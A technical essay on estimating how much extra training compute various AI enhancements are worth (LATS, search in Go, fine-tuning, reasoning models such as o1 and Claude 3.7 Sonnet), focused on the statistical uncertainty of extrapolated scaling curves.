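*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes LATS, a method built on ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up. ReAct follows one line of action, while LATS proposes several next steps at each point, has the model rate them, and pursues the most promising. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and uses it in later attempts.

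GPT-3.5 with ReAct correctly answered 32% of 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. With the best version of LATS, which first tries to answer from memory and looks things up only if that fails, it answered 71% correctly. The 39-point difference is the gain used in the published estimate.

The agent reached that score with unusual help, since it received feedback on whether its answer was right and could make up to 50 attempts. Repeated guessing alone doesn't explain the result, because sampling ReAct 50 times raised its score only to 38%. But an agent in ordinary use doesn't get this feedback, and neither did the models that define the baseline.

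The slope comes from another paper. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 HotpotQA questions with three kinds of prompt. Davidson and colleagues used the scores for plain prompting, 22.4% and 37.2%, and rounded the difference to 15 points. The other prompts give different slopes:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | CEG, straight line (own calculation) | CEG, logistic (own calculation) |
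|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 22.4% | 37.2% | 430 | 200 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% | 45.0% | 200 | 160 |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 42.0% | 4,800 | 3,900 |

Here the shape of the curve changes the estimate by at most about a factor of two, while the choice of prompt changes it by a factor of more than twenty. The shape has little effect because the LATS scores are far from both 0% and 100%, in the range where a logistic curve is nearly straight. The ReAct row is arguably the right one to use, since the 39 points are a gain over ReAct, and its estimate is about eleven times the plain-prompt estimate. However, the two papers' versions of ReAct differ, since Chen and colleagues gave their models a Google search tool, while Zhou and colleagues used calls that search for and retrieve Wikipedia text.

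The CEG also depends on the version of LATS. The version that uses only ReAct prompting scored 63%, a gain of 31 points, which gives a CEG of about 120 at the plain-prompt slope.

The compute ratio adds further uncertainty because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If GPT-4 took R times as much compute as GPT-3.5, a straight line through the two scores gives

CEG = R^(39/15) = R^2.6

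Extrapolation is more sensitive to the assumed ratio than a lower bound is, because it raises the ratio to a power that grows with the distance past the data. A ratio of 5 gives an estimate of 66 instead of 400, and a ratio of 20 gives 2,400. In a lower bound, doubling the ratio only doubles the answer.

On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS solves 83.8% of the problems and GPT-4 with basic prompting solves 80.1%. From this comparison, Davidson and colleagues report a CEG of more than 10 without needing a fitted line. The HotpotQA scores don't support a much stronger claim.

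### Search in Go and poker

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs that beat leading professionals, has made the widely repeated claim that search during play was worth as much as a network about 100,000 times larger, in both poker and Go. As part of the same wider argument, he observed in an interview with Imbue (2023) that language model developers were scaling up training while the cost of inference stayed fixed.

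The 100,000 multiplier is hard to trace to a calculation. Brown's Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, contrasts AlphaGo Zero without search with the full system, but the text of his slides contains neither that number nor a derivation. In their notes to an interview with him, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the Latent Space hosts put the equivalence at 1,000 to 10,000 times the model size and call it well understood.

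For Go, we can at least reconstruct the kind of calculation that would produce such a figure. AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which predicts moves and the eventual winner, with a search algorithm (Google DeepMind, 2017). With the search switched off, the network chooses moves by itself.

Go players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A 200-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero with search, more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

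The calculation also needs a rating for the network alone and the number of rating points gained per doubling of the network. Suppose the network alone rates about 3,000, so that search adds about 2,200 points. The equivalent increase in size is then 2^(2,200 / points per doubling):

| Rating points per doubling | Equivalent increase (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 million |
| 120 | 330,000 |
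| 132 | 100,000 |
| 150 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 2,000 |

The claim therefore holds if each doubling adds about 130 points. That value is reasonable, but so are nearby values, and raising or lowering it by 20 points changes the answer by a factor of three or more.

The best measured slope for comparison comes from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ratings rose by 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute, or about 150 per doubling. Applying that slope to the gap in Go gives a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 26,000.

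AlphaGo Zero's training runs suggest a steeper slope. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), the program passed a rating of 4,000 after three days of training, and an expanded version reached almost 5,200 after 40 days. That is a gain of at most 1,200 points for 13 times the training time, or about 320 points per doubling. At that rate, search would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by only about 120. The slope per doubling of compute is lower if the expanded version also used more compute per day, and both ratings include search, so they don't measure how the network alone would improve. The available Go results therefore constrain the answer only weakly.

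Unlike benchmark percentages, ratings have no maximum, so a straight line fitted to them never predicts an impossible score, and the formula always returns a finite answer. The extrapolation still assumes a constant slope from 3,000 to 5,200, a range in which nobody has tested a network without search. The rating scale doesn't guarantee a constant slope, because rating differences express odds of winning, and a given improvement in those odds may take far more compute among strong players than among weak ones.

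The results in Hex show where a constant slope can fail. As compute increased, the best rating stayed flat at first, then climbed steadily, and stopped at perfect play. Jones's best models matched MoHex, a program that already played perfectly on the boards he used. A line fitted to the climb would have assigned compute budgets to ratings above perfect play, which are impossible. The game sets this ceiling, even though the rating scale has none. Jones also found that each individual model levelled off during training, and the steady climb appears only in the best results at each level of compute across models of different sizes.

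Go is too complex for anyone to know how far a rating of 5,200 is from perfect play, but chess gives some reason for caution. *Truth from Zero* reports that AlphaZero stayed under 3,500 in chess, less than 700 points ahead of the best humans, and discusses this under the heading "Bumping Against Perfection". If a network without search also gained less and less as it approached perfect play, its equivalent size would be larger than the straight line implies, or might not exist.

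The Go comparison also departs from the definition of a CEG. AlphaGo Zero used search throughout its self-play training, so the network had already learned from games that search had improved, and running it alone does not make it a model without the enhancement. The comparison also gives a multiple of network size, whereas a CEG is a multiple of training compute. A network 100,000 times larger would need 100,000 times the compute if the number of training examples stayed the same, but 100,000² (ten billion) times if the examples increased in proportion to the network.

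Less data is available for poker. According to Brown's slides, Claudico, his team's 2015 program, lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hundred hands over 80,000 hands. This margin measures strength against particular opponents, and converting it into a multiple of training compute would require a curve of poker results against training compute.

Jones measured the tradeoff between search and training directly, in Hex. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut search compute by a factor of about 15 with no loss of strength. His searches ranged from 1 to 512 positions per move. At the measured rate, going from the smallest search to the largest is equivalent to about a 200-fold increase in training compute. Matching a 100,000-fold increase would take a search about 15⁵, or 760,000, times larger than his smallest, and about 1,500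 times larger than his largest.

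## How much error an extended curve carries

Even if a straight line is the right shape for PaLM's scores on MATH, the CEG of 1.1 million for Minerva with voting is uncertain, because the line's slope comes from only three noisy scores. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate this uncertainty.

### Reading a curve backwards

Inferring compute from a known score is an example of what statisticians call inverse prediction, or calibration, which chemists do routinely. In *investr*, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban use 32 water samples of known arsenic content to fit a line that predicts a field test's reading from the true content. They then use the line to infer the content of a new sample that reads 3.0. They estimate 2.93, with a 90% interval from 2.60 to 3.26.

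Let b be the slope of the baseline line in points per tenfold increase in compute (the s of the earlier formula). An error of d points in the enhanced score then multiplies the implied compute, and therefore the CEG, by 10^(d/b). PaLM's slope on MATH is 4, so a one-point error changes the CEG by a factor of 1.8 and a three-point error by a factor of 5.6. On GPQA Diamond, where the slope is 12, Epoch AI lists standard errors of mostly 1.5 to 4 points per model, which correspond to factors of 1.3 to 2.2.

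An error in the slope changes the estimate more, because it scales the whole distance from the centre of the data. For Minerva with voting, the implied compute lies 5.1 orders of magnitude above the average PaLM model. If the true slope were 10% lower, that distance would grow by 0.57 orders of magnitude, and the CEG would be 3.7 times as large.

The usual approximation for the standard error of the implied compute, in orders of magnitude, combines both effects:

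SE(x₀) = (σ / b) × √(1/m + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here x₀ is the logarithm of the implied compute, and x̄ is the average log compute of the baseline models. σ is the typical scatter of the baseline scores around the line, n is the number of baseline models, and m is the number of independent measurements of the enhanced score. Sxx is the sum of the baseline models' squared distances from x̄, so a family that spans a wide range of compute has a large Sxx and a more precisely estimated slope. Only the last term depends on the distance between x₀ and x̄, and it dominates when x₀ is far from the baseline data.

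For the PaLM family, σ is 0.53 points, n is 3, m is 1 and Sxx is 1.67.

| Score read off the PaLM line | Distance from the centre (orders of magnitude) | Standard error (orders of magnitude) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 (the centre) | 0 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 14.1 (fine-tuning) | 2.3 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 25.4 (fine-tuning and voting) | 5.1 | 0.55 | 3.5 |

The standard error, a factor of 3.5, understates the uncertainty because fitting two parameters to three models leaves σ barely known. A 95% interval normally extends about two standard errors either way, but here the multiplier is 12.7, so the margin is about seven orders of magnitude. The interval would run from a CEG of 0.1 to one of 10 trillion. Even these bounds are unreliable, because the approximation breaks down when the slope is this uncertain.

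### Fieller's interval

The implied compute is a ratio with the slope in the denominator. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has neither an expected value nor a variance, because there is always some chance that the denominator falls very close to zero and the ratio becomes enormous.

The statistician Edgar Fieller solved the problem in papers from the 1930s to the 1950s. His method tests every possible amount of compute in turn and keeps those that the data cannot rule out. A value x stays in the interval if

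|p∗ − f(x)| ≤ t × σ × √(1/m + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

where p∗ is the enhanced score, f is the fitted line and t is the multiplier for the chosen confidence level.

On a graph, the right-hand side is a band around the fitted line that widens in both directions. A horizontal line at the enhanced score enters the band at one amount of compute and leaves it at another, and the interval lies between them. When the slope is poorly determined, the band's lower edge never climbs to the enhanced score, so the horizontal line never leaves the band and the interval has no upper end. The condition for a finite interval is that

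g = t²σ² / (b² × Sxx)

is below 1. This is the same as requiring the slope to differ significantly from zero at the chosen level. As *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) sets out, there are three possible results: an ordinary interval, everything except a gap, or every value whatsoever.

Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount, unless the true ratio is known to be bounded. An infinite interval is therefore not a reason to switch to such a method. The theorem applies to the standard-error formula above and to the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data. Reporting only the finite intervals doesn't help, because the confidence level among those cases can be arbitrarily low.

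Davidson and colleagues argue that many uncertain estimates are informative together. This assumes that errors average out, which they may not do for ratios. Franz describes an extreme case in which the numerator and denominator both vary around zero, and the average of a thousand ratios is no more precise than a single ratio. Extrapolated CEGs are rarely that bad, but a median would be a safer summary than a mean in a survey.

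### The three PaLM points

The line fitted to PaLM's scores passes through 1.28, 4.83 and 8.59, while the actual scores are 1.5, 4.4 and 8.8, which leaves residuals of 0.22, −0.43 and 0.21. Their squares sum to 0.281. Dividing by the one remaining degree of freedom (three scores minus two fitted parameters) and taking the square root gives σ = 0.53. The standard error of the slope is σ/√Sxx = 0.53/1.29 = 0.41. The slope is 4.00, about 9.8 times its standard error.

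The slope's t-value of 9.8 is below the 95% threshold, which is 12.7 with one degree of freedom, although it would be overwhelming evidence of a trend in most settings. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −1.2 to 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, which includes zero, and g is 1.7. The interval for the CEG therefore has no upper limit, even if the true relationship is exactly a straight line. Using PaLM's exact parameter counts raises the t-value to 10.7, which is still below the threshold.

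The table gives Fieller's intervals for fine-tuning and voting together. The logistic fit is the one with a 100% ceiling, and its scatter is measured in log-odds.

| Curve (own calculation) | t-value of slope | CEG | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.8 | 1.1 million | 7,600 to 4 × 10¹⁵ | above 700, or below 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Logistic | 7.7 | 1,000 | 44 to 2 × 10¹³ | above 2.5, or below 0.1 |

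The lower pieces of the 95% intervals come from curves that slope downwards, on which a better score implies less compute. Anyone sure that PaLM's scores rise with compute can discard those pieces. For the straight line, that leaves a factor of more than 700, but only if scores do follow that line. The factor of 67 comes from comparing two real models and doesn't depend on that assumption.

At 90% confidence the threshold drops to 6.3, and both intervals become finite, though they span about twelve orders of magnitude. The straight line's interval starts at 7,600, so it excludes the logistic estimate of 1,000, even though the logistic curve fits the same three scores about equally well.

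With a fourth PaLM model and the same slope and scatter, the interval would have been finite, because the 95% threshold is 4.3 with two degrees of freedom. The survey's minimum of three scales leaves one degree of freedom, the fewest this method can use. A line through two models has no residuals, so the method gives no interval.

### Close to the ceiling

A logistic curve has no single slope, so the cost of an error depends on where the enhanced score falls. Write L for the ceiling and k for the amount by which the natural logarithm of p/(L − p) rises with each tenfold increase in compute. Near a score of p, a small error of d points becomes about

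d × L / (k × p × (L − p))

orders of magnitude. As p approaches L, the denominator goes to zero. With a ceiling of 100, one point at a score of 95 costs about five times as many orders of magnitude as one point at 50.

The error depends on the curve's ceiling as well as the score. Suppose another invented family of models, trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 25%, 50% and 75%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% passes through all three points. A refitted curve with a ceiling of 97% comes within 0.4 percentage points of each score, so no realistic test could tell the two curves apart. The CEGs below are for an enhancement applied to the 10²⁴ FLOP model.

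| Enhanced score | CEG, ceiling at 100% | CEG, ceiling at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 94 | 320 | 890 |
| 95 | 480 | 2,100 |
| 96 | 780 | 8,500 |

Raising the enhanced model's score from 94 to 96 multiplies the CEG by 2.4 under the higher ceiling and by nearly 10 under the lower one. At a score of 95, the choice of ceiling changes the estimate by a factor of 4. Uncertainty in the score and the ceiling together spans a factor of 27, and both extremes are plausible. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true success rate of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so scores of 94 and 96 are both within one standard error of the true rate. At a score of 60, which is inside the fitted range, neither source of uncertainty matters.

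Mislabelled questions are one reason nobody knows the true ceiling. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that knows every answer scores 97%. Ambiguous questions have a similar but weaker effect. If 6% of questions have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a perfect model would get about half of them and also score 97%. A model can still score above 97% in either case by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or by having seen the key in its training text.

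When the best plain model scores 75%, the baseline scores can't show whether the ceiling is 97% or 100%, because the two curves nearly coincide that far below the ceiling. Experts would have to recheck the questions, and they may disagree on hard ones. Setting the ceiling at 100% because no score can be higher is also an assumption, and for scores near the top it gives a lower CEG than a ceiling of 97%.

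### Tests on real benchmarks

So far the calculations have assumed that scores follow some smooth rising curve. Researchers have tested that assumption, with mixed results.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) recount in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that early attempts predicted benchmark scores directly from model size, data or compute, and often found a noisy relationship. Many later researchers instead used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. Two models with the same loss tend to get the same benchmark scores, even if they differ in size or in the amount of text they were trained on. Estimating a CEG requires relating scores to compute, either directly, through the older and noisier relationship, or through two fits, one from compute to loss and one from loss to score.

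The fits often fail even when they predict task scores from loss. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth curve that a simple transformation makes linear. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied noisily, or jumped after a flat stretch.

They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one group's models followed a clean trend, while the other's rose and fell. The groups had trained on some of the same text, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, apparently because they covered too narrow a range of loss.

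This evidence shows how often a simple curve fits, but it doesn't give an error for extrapolating any particular distance. A curve must fit the existing data well to extrapolate accurately, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that it will. Lourie and colleagues also say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. The models in one of the two groups had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than those behind most CEG estimates.

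Two other results are more encouraging, and support extrapolating within a single family such as PaLM, whose three models were trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and even the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when one group controls the training.

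There is much less support for extending a curve when the baseline combines many developers' models. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V2 scores 42% on GPQA Diamond with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scores 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 should have scored 16 points higher than DeepSeek-V2. It scored 9 points lower, and that 25-point discrepancy corresponds to about a hundredfold difference in compute. Sampling error is far too small to explain it. DeepSeek-V2 came out a year later, and its developers presumably had better data and methods.

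### Fitting on older models and testing on newer ones

The largest recent test is in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It used about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and about 2,400 new ones, on six benchmarks. Most of the models had been trained further after pretraining, for example by instruction tuning. The researchers fitted a capability boundary rather than an average curve. The boundary is the score that 98% of models built with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They avoided the maximum because it can be an outlier. One model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best from the same base scored 8%. Such outliers can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions, though Zhang and colleagues did not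 investigate this case.

They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary on each of the first three, and tested it on the next. They mainly measured coverage, the share of newer models that score at or below the boundary. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test), coverage was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where newer models exceeded the old boundary too often in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

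Coverage within two points of the target does not by itself show that a boundary is accurate, because a boundary drawn at 100% for every model would have 100% coverage and also be off by two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report pinball loss, which penalises boundaries that are too high as well as too low. Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, a sigmoid had a pinball loss of 0.0049 on newer models, against 0.0062 for a flat line that ignores compute. A more flexible rising curve did no better than the sigmoid, which is some support for using S-curves.

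For extrapolated CEGs, though, the test's design matters more than its scores. Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary on a few months of new releases, and only where the older and newer models overlapped in compute, specifically to avoid extrapolation. In a further check on models released up to March 2026, the boundaries were still above the best scores, again with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5.

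Their results for plain pretrained models are less favourable. Larger models often scored below smaller ones, so the scores did not rise steadily with compute, while the upper boundary for models with further training rose much more consistently. Estimating a CEG requires a baseline without enhancements. The more predictable curve already includes the effects of many enhancements, so the estimate has to rely on the less regular curve for pretrained models.

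In mathematics, the relationship also changes over time. Using a separate model that includes release dates, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest releases in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A baseline curve for mathematics therefore depends heavily on which years' models are included, and many of the largest published CEGs are for mathematics.

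### Three kinds of error

Fieller's interval covers sampling error from the limited number of questions on a test. It also covers other differences between models, provided that they look like random scatter around the line. Where there are too few models to measure the scatter, the number of questions still sets a minimum for the error. For example, the LATS estimate of about 400 rests on tests of 100 and 500 questions. Fieller's method gives that CEG a 95% interval of about 40 to 37,000, assuming that all four scores are independent and the tenfold compute ratio is correct. The real interval may be somewhat narrower, because models that answer the same questions tend to miss the same ones.

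The interval does not cover errors in compute, because the method treats every model's compute as exact. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's compute runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its figure for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 uses a speculative parameter count and could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate for Mistral Large is based on a reported budget of about 20 million euros and assumptions about the chips' price and efficiency.

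The effect of errors in estimated compute depends on which models they affect. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the error cancels in the ratio. If only the enhanced model's estimate is wrong, the CEG is wrong by the same factor, so halving that estimate doubles the CEG. Independent errors across the baseline family are worse because they flatten the fitted slope. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude and the estimates have errors of a quarter, the fitted slope will be about 20% too low on average. With a true slope of 12 points per order of magnitude, an enhancement worth 24 points would then appear to have a CEG of about 320 instead of 100. Measurement-error models can correct for this, but only if the size of the errors is known.

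An interval computed from a single fitted curve doesn't account for the error from choosing the wrong functional form. Researchers can get some idea of this error by leaving out the largest model and predicting its score from the smaller ones. For PaLM on MATH, a straight line through the two smaller models predicts 7.5% for the largest, and a logistic curve predicts 12.9%. The actual score is 8.8%. When the curves are used to estimate the compute needed to reach 8.8%, the straight line overestimates it by a factor of 2.6, and the logistic curve underestimates it by a factor of 2.2. Both errors come from extrapolating less than one order of magnitude in compute, while the straight-line estimate for Minerva with voting extends more than four orders of magnitude beyond the largest PaLM.

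## Estimates for reasoning models

In August 2025, almost a year after OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. GPT-4o has no reasoning training and is probably the model o1 was built on. The estimate for GPQA Diamond was about nine times as much compute. This CEG is much smaller than Minerva's 1.1 million, but a small CEG can also be wrong, and its accuracy depends heavily on how far o1's score lies above those of the baseline models.

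### A factor of nine on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and inverted it at the score of o1-high (o1 set to high thinking effort), with GPT-4o as the base model. It repeated this on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style practice problems, and for the reasoning models o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high. The estimated gains range from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

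Anthropic was the only other developer for which Epoch AI could make an estimate. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, because Anthropic describes the newer model as an "upgraded version" of the older one. Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without "extended thinking" and set how many tokens it may use. The CEGs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover about the same range as OpenAI's.

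The results are less consistent in their details. The GPT models gain more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gain more on MATH. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude's CEG on Mock AIME is four times its CEG on GPQA Diamond. I think these differences are only weak evidence of where reasoning helps most, because each curve is based on so few models.

Epoch AI thinks the gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks, and about as large as the gains from many earlier enhancements, though it may apply to more tasks. To see how widely it applies, Epoch AI compared average scores with and without reasoning training on all the benchmarks it tracks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The benchmarks without improvement, where the CEG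 is about 1, include a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

The three benchmarks with CEGs all consist of mathematics or science questions with a definite answer. Developers can check the answers automatically, so the questions are well suited to reinforcement learning. A central value of 10 therefore applies to favourable tasks, and Epoch AI warns that common benchmarks over-represent such tasks.

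### Doubtful pairs and contaminated baselines

Outsiders often have to guess which non-reasoning model a reasoning model was built on. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o and o3 its most speculative pair, since o3 may instead be built on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. If GPT-4.1 was trained with twice as much compute as GPT-4o, o3's CEG would be half as large. If it was trained with the same compute but better data, the CEG would stay the same, because the formula doesn't include the base model's score. The estimate would then attribute the benefit of the better data to reasoning training. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have the same problem, since Anthropic may have improved the model in other ways too.

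OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table lists it as "Not known" and gives a figure for only one GPT model, the original GPT-4. A curve through the GPT series therefore needs outside estimates for most of its points, and so does the final division by GPT-4o's compute. The compute used for reasoning training matters much less. Epoch AI thinks it added less than 20% to the base model's compute, and counting the full 20% would lower a CEG of 9 only to 7.5.

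Epoch AI didn't attempt estimates for most other developers because it had too little data. It had too few Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models to fit a good curve, no clear reasoning counterpart for Llama, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

Even with enough data, comparing DeepSeek's models would have raised a further problem. V3, the plain model that the reasoning model R1 builds on, is a contaminated baseline because DeepSeek partly distilled it from an earlier version of R1 (itself built on the older V2.5). V3 therefore already has some of the benefit that the comparison should measure. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning, which not everyone would count as reasoning training.

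Contamination of this kind tends to make the CEG too small, because it mostly affects the newest and largest models and so steepens the curve. In the invented family that scored 20%, 40% and 60%, the straight-line fit gave a CEG of 40 for an enhanced score of 72%. If reasoning data had lifted the largest model from 60% to 70%, the fitted slope would rise from 20 to 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the same enhanced score would give a CEG of 14.

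### Progress in pretraining

A similar bias arises even without reasoning data. Developers find better ways to pretrain models every year, so the later models in a family benefit from better methods as well as more compute. Plotting scores against compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. The curve is then too steep, which makes an enhancement seem to be worth less compute than it is.

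For example, suppose that compute quadruples each year along the baseline family, while better methods halve the compute needed for any given score. A year's progress then appears to come from four times the compute, but with fixed methods it would have taken eight times. A CEG of 9 on the fitted curve corresponds to about 1.6 years of progress, since 4^1.585 is 9. With fixed methods, the same improvement would take 8^1.585, or 27, times the compute. If better methods instead cut the compute needed to a third each year, it would take 12^1.585, or about 50, times the compute.

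Epoch AI acknowledges that it neglected this progress and may therefore have underestimated the gain. But if better methods put GPT-4o above the fitted curve, its surplus inflates o1's CEG. Which error is larger depends on where the curve passes relative to GPT-4o. I suspect the steep slope matters more for large gains, because its effect grows with distance along the curve, while GPT-4o's surplus is fixed.

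### GPT-4.5 as a check

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest GPT model without reasoning training, in February 2025. The company has not disclosed its compute, but outside estimates put it at about ten times GPT-4's, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This makes it the nearest thing to the model that step 3 of the definition asks for. OpenAI's own scores, rounded, are:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
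| GPQA Diamond | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 37% | 74% |

On GPQA Diamond, o1 scores just above the range of the plain models. The test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and a lead of six points could be due to chance. On the AIME, o1 scores twice as high as GPT-4.5, a gap too large to be due to chance even with 30 problems. The CEG for o1 can therefore be measured almost directly on GPQA Diamond, but estimating it on the AIME requires substantial extrapolation.

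We can redo the estimate with a curve through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 alone. The result depends on the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. That ratio is about 10 if GPT-4o used as much compute as GPT-4, and about 5 if it used twice as much.

| Benchmark | Assumed compute ratio | CEG, straight line (own calculation) | CEG, logistic (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 9 | 10 |
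| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 23 | 27 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 | 42 | 21 |
| AIME 2024 | 10 | 210 | 77 |

With a ratio of 5, the GPQA estimate matches Epoch AI's factor of nine. On GPQA, the choice of curve matters little, but doubling the ratio raises the CEG about two and a half times. On the AIME, changing the curve changes the estimate by a factor of two to three, and changing the ratio changes it by a factor of four or five. As with LATS, two points are too few to estimate the error, so these figures are only a rough check.

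The estimate also depends heavily on the baseline family. At the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute that Epoch AI found across many developers' models, o1's 23-point lead over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond would be worth a factor of about 80. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the slope is 17 to 24 points, depending on the compute ratio between them. This steeper slope may be better because it compares two models from one developer. But it may also reflect nine months of progress in pretraining, and OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.5, which it released after o1, on outputs from reasoning models. Either would steepen the slope and make the CEG too small.

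Reasoning models also outscore GPT-4.5 outside mathematics. Epoch AI reports that o1 and two versions of the smaller o3-mini all rank above it on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. If GPT-4.5 took at least five times as much compute as GPT-4o, then o1's CEG on that test exceeds 5, a lower bound that doesn't require fitting a curve.

### Training and thinking time

Reinforcement learning changes the base model's parameters, and the resulting reasoning model also writes much longer answers. The CEG measures the combined effect of both changes, although developers pay for training once and for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

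Outsiders can separate the gains from training and thinking time in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the same model runs with and without extended thinking. Epoch AI divided the CEG with thinking by the CEG without it and found that training and thinking time contributed roughly equal factors. For example, a CEG of 10 would be a factor of about 3.2 from training multiplied by about 3.2 from thinking time.

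The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes from the same data that most of the gain came from longer thinking. He plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic axis, and the scores lie close to a straight line. Extending the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shorter answers gives the score Claude 3.7 Sonnet would get at that length. The gap between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement is the gain from longer thinking.

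| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The two analyses disagree mainly about where to draw the boundary between training and thinking. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to thinking. If answers grew thirtyfold in all, and the first factor of 2.5 came with thinking switched off, that first step would cover 27% of the distance along Ord's line. Counting it as training would lower the share of the gain from longer thinking to 46% on GPQA Diamond, 60% on MATH and 67% on Mock AIME.

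Most of the remaining difference arises because Ord divides up percentage points, while Epoch AI divides up orders of magnitude of compute. Both methods give the same split on a straight baseline but not on a sigmoid, where points near the bottom take more compute than points in the middle. For example, if the plain model scores 5% on Mock AIME, training raises it to 21%, and thinking raises it to 54%, then training accounts for a third of the points but about half of the orders of magnitude on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

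So the two results are compatible, and which one to use depends on the question. Ord's suits questions about cost, because it holds the length of the answer fixed. But neither analysis shows the effect of thinking time alone. Long chains of thought help because reinforcement learning taught the model to use them, and a model without that training would probably gain much less from the same number of tokens. Ord accepts this, and describes the ability to use longer chains as perhaps the most important legacy of reinforcement learning. His linear fit also can't hold down to a score of zero, but when he replaces it with a sigmoid, he finds that training still contributes the smaller part on Mock AIME.

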